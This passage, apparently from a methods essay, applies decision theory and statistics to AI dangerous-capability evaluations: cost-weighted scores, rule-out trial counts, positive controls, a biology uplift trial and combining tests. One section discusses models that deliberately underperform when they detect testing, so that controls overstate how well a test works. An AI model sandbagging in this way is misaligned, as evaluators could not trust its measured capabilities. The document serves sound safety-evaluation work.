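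The formula gives sensible answers for tests 1 and 2 as well. If people agree only that the threshold for the safeguard is between 0.5% and 5%, the average regret is 0.014 for test 2 and 0.019 for test 1. For the two-month delay, where the threshold could be from 2.5% to 50%, the average regret is 0.060 for test 2 and 0.038 for test 1.

The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Assel and colleagues say they sometimes use the Brier score early in building a model, and they allow that a cost-adjusted version might work well. They also point out that a range complicates a comparison only if the ranking of the tests changes within it. If one test has the highest net benefit throughout the plausible range, there is no need to average over it.

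Restricting the range of thresholds can change which model a doctor should use. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen for women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but the suggested thresholds include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models of that risk. The one they had tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.042, against 0.026 for the other three), but its regret over thresholds from 1.66% to 3% was about 18% lower than theirs.

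The comparison omits the strategy of treating every woman. By the formula above, before dividing by 2(b − a), that strategy would score about 0.00061, compared with 0.00055 for the tuned model and 0.00066 for the other three models. Those three therefore appear to be worse at these thresholds than treating every woman without a model.

### Giving some costs more weight than others

Weighting a range of thresholds equally assumes that every threshold inside it is equally plausible and every threshold outside it is impossible. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, let the weights vary smoothly instead. One of their weightings, a Beta(2, 8) distribution, peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, where a miss is as bad as seven needless actions, and puts 2% of its weight on thresholds above 50%.

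The weights can describe differences between people as well as uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer patients considering aggressive surgery. Younger patients have more years to gain, so their threshold might be 10%, compared with 20% for older patients. A predicted risk of 15% would justify surgery for a younger patient but not for an older one. Net benefit at any single threshold would be wrong for one of the groups.

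Flores and colleagues prefer a plain range because doctors can say which thresholds are too low or too high, but would struggle to say how spread out a Beta distribution should be. That is a fair point, but clipping to a plain range makes all probabilities below it equivalent. If the range starts at 1.66%, a model that reports 1% for a patient whose true risk is 0.1% is not penalised. This error matters only if somebody wants to use the model at a threshold below the range. Zhu and colleagues' score still penalises such errors, because it gives every threshold some weight.

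Flores and colleagues object to averaging net benefit itself over the range, because its unit, B, can change with the threshold. Suppose patients agree on how bad an untreated cancer is but disagree about the side effects of treatment. A patient who minds the side effects more has a higher threshold and gains less from being treated correctly, yet net benefit counts that gain as 1 for everyone. Regret avoids this problem by measuring every loss as a share of the harm that treatment would prevent, and that harm is the same for all these patients.

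With dangerous capabilities, however, people usually disagree more about the harm than about the cost of acting. Suppose a delay costs $10 million and would prevent either $50 million or $500 million of harm, with equal probability. The two thresholds are 20% and 2%. Averaging regret over these thresholds would favour test 1, because measuring losses as a share of the harm makes the $500 million case count no more than the $50 million one. A developer who can't find out which figure is right should average the harms first, which gives $275 million and a threshold of 3.6%, where test 2 is better. Averaging over thresholds is more appropriate when several people will use a test and they have their own thresholds but face similar harm.

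### When staff can act on only a fixed number of cases

So far, we have assumed that the developer can act on as many cases as the threshold justifies. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds can't do that, and neither can a team with time to investigate 100 suspicious accounts a day, so each case they take on displaces another.

Suppose staff can act on K cases, P cases have the condition, and T of the K cases they choose have it. They then raise K − T false alarms and miss P − T cases, at a total cost of

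$$C(K-T) + B(P-T) = CK + BP - (B+C)\,T.$$

Only T depends on the test, so the best test puts the most true positives among the K cases, whatever the cost ratio. Flores and colleagues show that precision (T/K), recall (T/P) and net benefit rank tests identically when K is fixed. The cost ratio still matters for deciding how large K should be.

A limit on how many safeguards staff can add can reverse the choice between tests 1 and 2. Test 2 was better when the developer could add the safeguard to as many models as it wanted. If staff can add it to only 100 of 1,000 models, they should choose 100 that test positive. They would then safeguard about 47 dangerous models with test 1 but only about 18 with test 2, because most of test 2's positives are false alarms. Test 2 is better only if staff can safeguard more than about 490 models.

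AUC can be misleading here too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They calculated how two of the resulting classifiers, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, would perform for a team that sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and loses $10 on each false alarm and $100 on each miss.

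| Cases reviewed each month | Caught by the classifier with the lower AUC | Caught by the classifier with the higher AUC | Monthly gain from the higher AUC (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 603 | 562 | −$4,500 |
| 20,000 | 1,287 | 1,351 | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,462 | 3,714 | $27,700 |

The classifier with the higher AUC does worse when the team can review only 5,000 cases. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks all the cases, but this team reviews only the top 0.5%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka present the figures as an illustration, because they chose and scored both classifiers on the same data and assumed a much lower base rate than the data had. They advise teams to choose a model by the objective they will use and then confirm the choice on new data.

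Flores and colleagues recommend AUC when capacity is unknown or varies. That recommendation seems too broad if capacity is known to be small. A team that expects to review between 3,000 and 8,000 cases could count the true positives at several capacities in that range and ignore the rest of the ranked list.

### What miscalibrated probabilities do

A test is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the condition occurs, so that about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% have the condition. Miscalibration has a different effect on each method of comparing tests. Assel and colleagues show this with four versions of one prediction model, again at a base rate of 20%. All four rank patients in the same order of risk, but three report risks that are too high or too low.

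| Version | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.75 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.75 | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.75 | 0.176 | 0.092 |

AUC is the same for all four because it depends only on the order of the scores. The number of true positives at a fixed capacity also depends only on that order, so miscalibration doesn't harm a team that just works down a ranked list.

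Net benefit falls when wrong probabilities move patients across the action threshold. The last version divides everyone's odds by about seven, so a patient with a true risk of 20% appears to have a risk of about 3%. A doctor with a threshold of 5% would wrongly leave that patient untreated. Both versions that underestimate risk have a lower net benefit than treating everyone (0.158). Overestimating risk reduces net benefit only slightly at this threshold, since most patients should have the treatment anyway. At a threshold of 20%, it reduces net benefit much more, from 0.072 to 0.042.

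The Brier score gets worse with miscalibration in either direction, but the size of the penalty doesn't reflect the harm done. The version that overestimates risk is better for these patients than the one that moderately underestimates it, yet has a worse Brier score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose true risk is 10%. A prediction of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100, which is better than the 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%. With an action threshold of 5%, the prediction of 25% would lead to the right decision and the prediction of 0% to the wrong one. Log loss would give the prediction of 0% an infinite expected penalty, because the event can happen.

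Hoessly also warns against treating a low Brier score as proof of good calibration, or comparing scores between populations. If every patient's true risk were 50%, perfect predictions would have an expected score of 0.25. In a population with the same 50% base rate, but where half the patients were certain to have the disease and the rest certain not to, perfect predictions would score zero. Evaluators who tried two capability tests on different sets of AI models therefore couldn't tell from the Brier scores which test was better.

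Miscalibration affects a range-restricted score only where it could change a decision at some threshold in the range. If the thresholds run from 5% to 20%, reporting 60% instead of 30% doesn't change the score, but reporting 4% instead of 15% does.

Miscalibration is often easier to fix than a poor ordering of cases. Flores and colleagues cite work showing that choosing the best cut-off for a miscalibrated model has the same effect as correcting its probabilities first. Both remedies require cases where the truth is known, which AI evaluators rarely have. Evaluators should therefore check whether they would still choose the same test if the reported probability of a dangerous capability were several times too low.

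## Deciding how much testing shows that a capability is absent

Testers who find no sign of a capability can easily underestimate the probability that it is present. Suppose they ask a model 20 times to break into a practice server and it fails every time. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would fail 20 times in a row 12% of the time, so the result is compatible with a 10% success rate. An attacker who could keep trying with such a model would probably get in.

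Ruling out a capability means finding it improbable enough that the protective action can be skipped. More trials make a test less likely to miss the capability by chance, but they can't fix a test that would miss it every time.

### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect unless the data would be surprising under that assumption. Small studies rarely produce surprising data, so the easiest way to get a reassuring result is to run a small study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes a different approach for studies of uplift, which is the ability to cause harm that a model gives people beyond what conventional tools give them. Researchers would first choose the smallest uplift that would worry them, such as a fivefold improvement, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If they found no significant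 difference, they would then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, also reverse the burden of proof. Let h be the harm rate, the share of trials in which the model does the dangerous thing. Testers choose a safety threshold, h\*, and start from the assumption that the model's rate is at least that high. They conclude that it is lower only if a model at the threshold would do so well by luck at most 5% of the time. When n independent trials produce no harmful output, this one-sided test requires

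$$(1-h^*)^n \le 0.05.$$

For a threshold of 1%, that takes 299 clean trials. If the model produces one harmful output, the testers need 473 trials in total, and if it produces two, they need 628.

Comparing the measured rate directly with the threshold is a much weaker check than the one-sided test. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied factories that approve a process when its measured quality reaches a fixed value. A process whose true quality is exactly at that value passes about half the time, even with a very large sample. Similarly, a policy of releasing any model with a measured harm rate below 1% would release a model whose true rate is 1% about half the time. The one-sided test would pass that model no more than 5% of the time.

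Testers can also work backwards from a clean result, one with no harmful outputs, to find which harm rates it rules out. At 95% confidence, the highest harm rate compatible with n clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. If 520 trials produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

The 95% confidence level means that a model that produces harmful outputs in 0.57% of trials would have only a 5% chance of getting through 520 trials without one. It is not the probability that the model is safe, which also depends on the base rate of dangerous models.

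A bound of 0.57% may also offer little protection. If attempts are independent, a model that produces harmful outputs at that rate has a 44% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts.

The false-certification probability is the chance that a model with harm rate h produces a clean result in n tests, or (1 − h)^n. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm, calculated it for a range of cases in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

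| True harm rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | Trials needed to bring it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

### Deriving the standard from the costs

The 5% in these calculations ignores what the errors cost. Kaur also derives a standard from the cost ratio, L, using the same rule that sets the best cut-off. The developer can leave the protective action undone if

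$$\text{likelihood ratio of a clean result} \le \frac{1}{L\times\text{prior odds}}.$$

For the safeguard decision, L is 99 and a base rate of 10% gives prior odds of 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/11, or about 0.091. A negative result on test 1 has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, so it could not justify leaving the safeguard off. For the delay, L is 4 and the limit is 2.25. With no test the ratio is 1, which is already below that limit, so the developer can release the model without testing it.

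The number of trials depends on how often the model would produce harmful outputs in each case. Let h₁ be the harm rate if the capability is present and h₀ the rate if the model is acceptable. Each clean trial multiplies the likelihood ratio by (1 − h₁)/(1 − h₀), so the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(L\times\text{prior odds})}{\ln\big((1-h_0)/(1-h_1)\big)}.$$

With L at 99 and a base rate of 10%, this gives the following numbers.

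| Harm rate if the capability is present | Harm rate if the model is acceptable | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 476 |
| 1% | 0 | 239 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 4,793 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,397 |

Disagreement about how bad a miss would be matters less here than disagreement about harm rates. If a miss were ten times worse (L = 990), the number of trials needed would increase from 476 to 934. With a base rate of 50% instead of 10%, it would increase to 913. If both harm rates were ten times lower, it would increase to 4,793.

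All these figures depend on four assumptions: the harm rate has one of two exact values, the trials are independent, the test requests are like those an attacker would make, and the model performs as well in the test as it would for an attacker.

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the dangerous one because safety reports most often claim to have halved a harm rate. A model with a rate of 0.5% would have only a 9% chance of producing no harmful output in 476 trials, so most acceptable models would fail the test. Even after a clean result, the probability that a model has the capability would be 1%, at which adding the safeguard and leaving it off are equally good. A test of 476 trials is therefore worth nothing. The best length for a test that allows no harmful outputs is 614 trials, and that test would be worth only 0.02 of a needless safeguard per model.

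If acceptable models never produce the harmful output, 1,000 trials would be worth almost 0.90, the value of a perfect test, so it makes sense to require a clean result. Otherwise the developer should run a longer test and allow some harmful outputs. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, each harmful output doubles the likelihood ratio and so cancels about 138 clean trials. A test of 2,000 trials that allowed up to ten harmful outputs would be worth about 0.42.

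### Stopping early and testing for several capabilities

Testers don't have to fix the number of trials in advance. In a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, they update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it crosses one of two limits chosen beforehand. Crossing the lower limit clears the model, and crossing the upper one ends the attempt to clear it. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, when the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees.

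A formula in *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, shows that the saving could hardly be much larger. Suppose a test clears a model at the safety threshold h\* with probability at most α, and fails to clear a model with an acceptable rate h with probability at most β. For that acceptable model, the average number of trials is at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(h,h^*)}, \quad\text{where}\quad \mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

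Suppose both error rates are 5%, the threshold is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. If the model's true rate is 0.5%, a sequential test needs at least 1,713 trials on average. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 3,100, so sequential testing could save at most about 45% of the trials in this case. This saving is an average, and a model near the threshold can take much longer to test.

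Testing for several capabilities creates more chances to clear a dangerous model by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for this, including the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, the permitted error rate for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of clean trials needed for each rises from 299 to 528.

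Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to be lenient with such corrections, which is consistent with recommending strict ones for a rule-out test, because both recommendations reduce the chance of missing real uplift. Their advice concerns studies that start by assuming there is no uplift, where a strict correction makes real uplift harder to detect. A rule-out test starts by assuming that the model is dangerous, so the same correction makes the model harder to clear.

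### What existing test suites can rule out

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several well-known reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims. Kaur reached a similar conclusion from an audit of eight widely used suites of test prompts. Kaur ran no new tests, but used the number of prompts in each suite to calculate what that suite could show at various assumed harm rates.

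At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%. At 0.1%, none of them is large enough, because the standard requires 2,995 prompts and the largest suite has 2,100. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has half that, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59% across the suites. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

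These figures overstate what the suites show about harmful help. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, so 2,100 correct answers would not put an upper limit on how often a model gives harmful help. The smallest, XSTest, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. The audit is therefore better evidence about how many prompts a test needs than about which suite to use.

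AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, appears to be large enough for the safeguard decision when the harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, since that requires 476 clean trials. But many prompts in such suites are variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts. The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect,

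$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the developer needs 905 prompts instead of 476. With 25 per family, it is 3.4 and the developer needs 1,619.

Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution. The test then needs 690 prompts for families of ten and 975 for families of 25. Both numbers are smaller than the design effect suggests, but AdvBench would still be too small if its prompts were this closely related.

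Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes lead to harm, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

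For very rare harms, the required number of trials exceeds anything testers could run. If they can run at most N trials, and the acceptable rate is a fraction r of the dangerous one, a clean result can meet the standard only when the dangerous rate is above roughly

$$h_{\min}\approx\frac{\ln(L\times\text{prior odds})}{N(1-r)}.$$

Kaur assumes a ceiling of 100,000 trials. For the safeguard decision, with r at one half, the limit is a harm rate of about 0.005%, or 1 in 21,000. Below that, no feasible benchmark could justify leaving the safeguard off, and the developer would need other kinds of evidence. Software can easily generate far more than 100,000 prompts, but making that many differ enough to count as independent trials would be much harder.

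Skilled testers can overcome this limit with a procedure that finds the capability more often. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and two have a ratio of 0.012, well below the 0.091 the safeguard decision requires. The success rate against dangerous models shows little without the rate against acceptable ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the developer would need six failures.

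These rates are invented. The campaigns also have to be independent, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last response, has run only one campaign. A second campaign has to start afresh, preferably with a different expert.

### From the test to what an attacker would do

These calculations bound the harm rate only on the kind of task that testers used. Kaur compared the prompts in two test suites with 9,089 real requests from users and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This shows only that the suites don't resemble ordinary use. Attackers' requests might resemble the test prompts more closely, but there is no large public collection of attackers' requests to check this against.

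In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) gives the example of a model that can find errors added to published laboratory protocols but may still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. The reverse is also possible, so a poor score on finding planted errors wouldn't rule out that a model could give practical help.

Attackers may also make many attempts and build on those that partly succeed. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tasks with several steps in a fixed order. They use a published evaluation of two Gemini 1.0 models, in which testers divided implementing a research paper into four steps. The testers ran each model ten times from a prepared starting point at each step, and all 40 runs failed.

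Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many single-step attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Based on the 40 failures, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, and a computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. If the model keeps the steps it has completed, the answer is only ten.

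The difference arises because the results are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every step. At that rate, a model that has to start again after each failure needs four successes in a row, which happens in about 0.006% of runs, while a model that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. Testers should therefore find out whether an attacker could save partial results before they say what a clean result covers.

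Both bounds also assume that the model would do no better starting from situations it reaches by itself than from ones testers prepared. The 40 runs can't test that assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates based on separate steps were lower than the model's actual success rate on the whole task.

### Why a clean result needs a positive control

A test may find nothing because it doesn't work. Laboratory scientists guard against this with a positive control, a sample they know contains what the test is meant to detect. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is a model that testers know has the capability. If the test doesn't find the capability in that model, a negative result on another model is no evidence that the capability is absent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists appropriate controls among the things that make an assessment valid,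 along with proper elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do.

GPT-4 Turbo's score on a security benchmark rose from 5% to 71% once it had better tools. After other researchers had shown what the model could do, testers could have used it as a control to check the original procedure, and they would have seen that the procedure missed most of the model's ability.

More trials don't fix such a procedure. As with test 1, if testers completely fail to bring out the capability in a share f of the models that have it, the likelihood ratio of a clean result cannot fall below f. The safeguard decision needs a ratio of 0.091, and the table shows how many clean trials that takes if the harm rate is 1% in the remaining dangerous models and zero in acceptable ones.

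| Share of dangerous models in which elicitation fails | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 239 |
| 5% | 313 |
| 9% | 688 |
| 10% | No number is enough |

The problem is worse if acceptable models also sometimes produce harmful outputs, because a very long run without any would then suggest that the test was broken. If unacceptable models produce harmful outputs 1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.5%, the standard becomes impossible to meet when the procedure fails for more than about 0.2% of models.

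One successful control shows that a procedure can work, but is little evidence of how often it fails. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, testers who found the capability in ten out of ten control models could conclude with 95% confidence only that the procedure fails on less than 26% of such models. To get that bound below 5%, they would need 59 successes out of 59. No developer is likely to have that many suitable models, so the estimate of f must rest partly on judgement. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models that could serve as controls, but hardly any report how often their procedures succeed on them.

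A control is least useful when the new model deliberately underperforms. If the control model performs at full ability and the new model underperforms because it can detect that it is being tested, the success rate on the control overstates how well the test works on the new model. Barnett and Thiergart discuss further training as a remedy, since training an underperforming model on the task might reveal its ability. They think this could work where people can supply examples, such as known software flaws. It would fail for abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody could write the examples.

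They also distinguish misuse from harm that a model might do on its own. To rule out misuse, testers only have to bring out more of the model's ability than attackers could. A negative result is much weaker evidence against the second kind of harm, because testers would have to find abilities that the model could use but no human had managed to elicit.

A decision requires only a low enough probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and for some models that is easy to justify. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on what a model can do, which is right if an upper limit means certainty and is a fair description of tests without controls. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin of safety, because better tools may add to a model's abilities after its release. A model that fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task would need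 an enormous improvement to become dangerous, while one that narrowly fails the task itself might need only better tools.

### A biology trial and the decisions it can inform

The laboratory trial with 153 participants shows how much a well-run study with a null result can settle. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

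The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A new trial would need roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as this one, to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself.

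Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. They later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. This makes better use of the data, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis because they chose the method after seeing the results.

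The meaning of the estimate depends on how much uplift counts as the dangerous capability. The table assumes that the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which closely reproduces the published interval and the 85.5%. The table applies the earlier action thresholds to the three decisions.

| Uplift that counts as the capability | Approximate probability | Safeguard (p\* = 1%) | Delay (p\* = 20%) | Cancel (p\* = 50%) |
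|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 times | 85% | Add it | Delay | Cancel |
| More than 1.5 times | 41% | Add it | Delay | Keep it |
| More than 2 times | 13% | Add it | Release | Keep it |
| More than 3 times | 0.9% | Leave it off | Release | Keep it |
| More than 5 times | under 0.01% | Leave it off | Release | Keep it |

A developer worried only about a fivefold uplift, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, could treat the trial as ruling it out for these models and users. If a threefold uplift is the concern, the case for leaving the safeguard off is fragile, because 0.9% is close to the threshold and depends on the exact shape of the curve. If a doubling counts, the trial justifies releasing the model on time but not leaving the safeguard off. The top row is unrealistic, since few people would cancel a model over a 10% improvement. Preventing such a small uplift would prevent little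 harm, so B would be smaller and the action threshold higher.

The trial had no positive control, such as a third group advised by an expert. If few participants in that group had finished either, eight weeks would have been too short to detect the benefit of even very good advice. The gains in the cell-growing task suggest that the trial could detect some kinds of help, but they are weak evidence that it could detect help with the harder tasks.

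Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have gained more from AI.

The models also dated from mid-2025. They included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived about six weeks into the trial. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave accurate advice more often. The trial's low estimate of uplift may therefore partly reflect errors that newer models no longer make, and a developer with a 2026 model should not apply the table's probabilities to it.

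## Combining tests and choosing when to run them

A developer who runs two tests needs a rule for what to do when the results differ. Test 1 catches 80% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. Test 2 catches 98% but raises false alarms on 50%. The developer could act only when both tests are positive, or act when either one is.

Suppose the errors are independent, so that among dangerous models a miss on one test doesn't change the chance of a miss on the other, and the same is true of false alarms among harmless models. Both tests are then positive for 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% of dangerous models and 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of harmless ones. Both are negative for 0.4% of dangerous models and 45% of harmless ones, so at least one is positive for 99.6% of dangerous models and 55% of harmless ones. The table gives the average gain over never acting, at a base rate of 10%.

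| Strategy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Safeguard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every model | 100% | 100% | 9.00 | −0.50 |
| Test 1 alone | 80% | 10% | 7.83 | 0.23 |
| Test 2 alone | 98% | 50% | 9.25 | −0.06 |
| Act if both are positive | 78.4% | 5% | 7.72 | 0.27 |
| Act if either is positive | 99.6% | 55% | 9.37 | −0.10 |

For the delay, the best rule is to require two positives, which is worth 0.27 per model, compared with 0.23 for test 1 alone. For the safeguard, the best rule is to act on either positive. Adding the safeguard to every model without testing already gains 9.00, and the two tests together add 0.37 to that, compared with 0.25 for test 2 alone. A developer who swapped the two rules would do worse on both decisions than with no test.

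The posterior after each combination of results explains why. With independent errors, the developer multiplies the prior odds by both likelihood ratios.

| Test 1 | Test 2 | Models per 1,000 | Probability of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 123 | 64% |
| Negative | Positive | 425 | 4.6% |
| Positive | Negative | 47 | 3.4% |
| Negative | Negative | 405 | 0.1% |

The developer should act on every combination of results whose probability is above the action threshold. Only the top row exceeds the 20% threshold for the delay, while the top three rows exceed the 1% threshold for the safeguard. With a threshold of 4%, the developer should follow test 2 and ignore test 1. There are 16 ways to turn two results into one verdict, but *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) notes that only three are efficient: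 requiring both positives, accepting either, and following one particular test alone.

Two positives would also justify cancelling a model, a decision with a threshold of 50%. Neither test could justify that alone, since a positive raises the probability to only 47% on test 1 and 18% on test 2.

### Screening with the cheaper test

The developer doesn't have to run both tests on every model. If the rule requires two positives, a model that test 2 clears will be released whatever test 1 finds. Test 2 flags 54.8% of models (98 dangerous and 450 harmless ones in every 1,000), and only those need test 1.

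Suppose test 1 costs 0.10 of a needless delay, as before, and test 2 costs 0.01. Running both on every model costs 0.11 per model, while screening with test 2 first costs 0.065 and leads to the same decisions. After subtracting testing costs, the staged procedure is worth 0.20 of a needless delay, compared with 0.13 for test 1 alone.

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual order in medicine, where a highly sensitive test comes first and a highly specific one confirms its positives, with HIV testing as the best-known example. The confirming test can be expensive because fewer people need it. But if the errors are independent, the order doesn't affect accuracy. Test 2 should go first here because it is cheaper. If the two tests cost the same, test 1 should go first because it flags only 17% of models, leaving fewer to retest.

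In either order, the second test can't correct a miss by the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a first test with poor sensitivity therefore gives the whole sequence poor sensitivity, even when the second test is excellent. If test 2 ran first, it would wrongly clear two of 100 dangerous models, and test 1 would then wrongly clear about 20 of the remaining 98.

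To decide on the safeguard, the developer should run test 1 on the opposite group, the 452 models in every 1,000 that test 2 clears, because a model that test 2 flags should have the safeguard anyway. Test 1 would flag 1.6 of the two dangerous models in this group and 45 of the 450 harmless ones, for a net gain of 1.6 × 99 − 45 = 113. That is 0.25 times the cost of a needless safeguard for each model retested. If a needless safeguard costs $100,000, test 1 is worth running on these models only if it costs less than $25,000 per model. An expensive expert evaluation may therefore be worth running to decide on a delay but not to decide on a cheap safeguard.

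AI companies also stage their testing, often using automated benchmarks to decide which models need slower and more expensive evaluations.

### When two tests fail on the same models

It is convenient to assume that two tests err independently, but the assumption is often wrong. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a study of testing for COVID-19, explains that when two tests agree more often than chance would predict, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first, the group it was meant to help.

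A covariance term measures the overlap. The formulas in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, imply that

$$P(\text{both miss}) = (1-\text{Se}_1)(1-\text{Se}_2) + \text{cov}.$$

The covariance is zero if the tests' misses are independent and positive if both tests tend to miss the same cases. The share of dangerous models missed by both test 1 and test 2 would be 0.4% if their misses were independent, but 2% if test 1 missed every dangerous model that test 2 missed.

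Böttcher and colleagues give limits that hold for any amount of overlap. If the errors overlap completely, requiring two positives gives the same error rates as test 1 alone, and accepting either positive gives the same error rates as test 2 alone. The developer would have paid for two tests and gained nothing over using the better one for each decision.

Adding a second test can even do harm when the tests' errors partly overlap. Suppose test 1 misses every dangerous model that test 2 misses, but their false alarms are independent. Adding the safeguard whenever either test is positive would then gain 9.21, less than the 9.25 from test 2 alone, because test 1 would only add needless safeguards. For the safeguard decision, test 1 is worth adding only if it catches more than 23% of the dangerous models that test 2 misses. It would catch 80% of them if the tests' errors were independent.

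Böttcher and colleagues measured how much the results of nine rapid COVID-19 antibody tests overlapped. When one test detected an infected person's antibodies, another was on average 42% more likely than usual to detect them too. Two tests with that overlap and a sensitivity of 60% each would together miss about 31% of infected people, instead of the 16% expected if their misses were independent. Among uninfected people, the results were close to independent.

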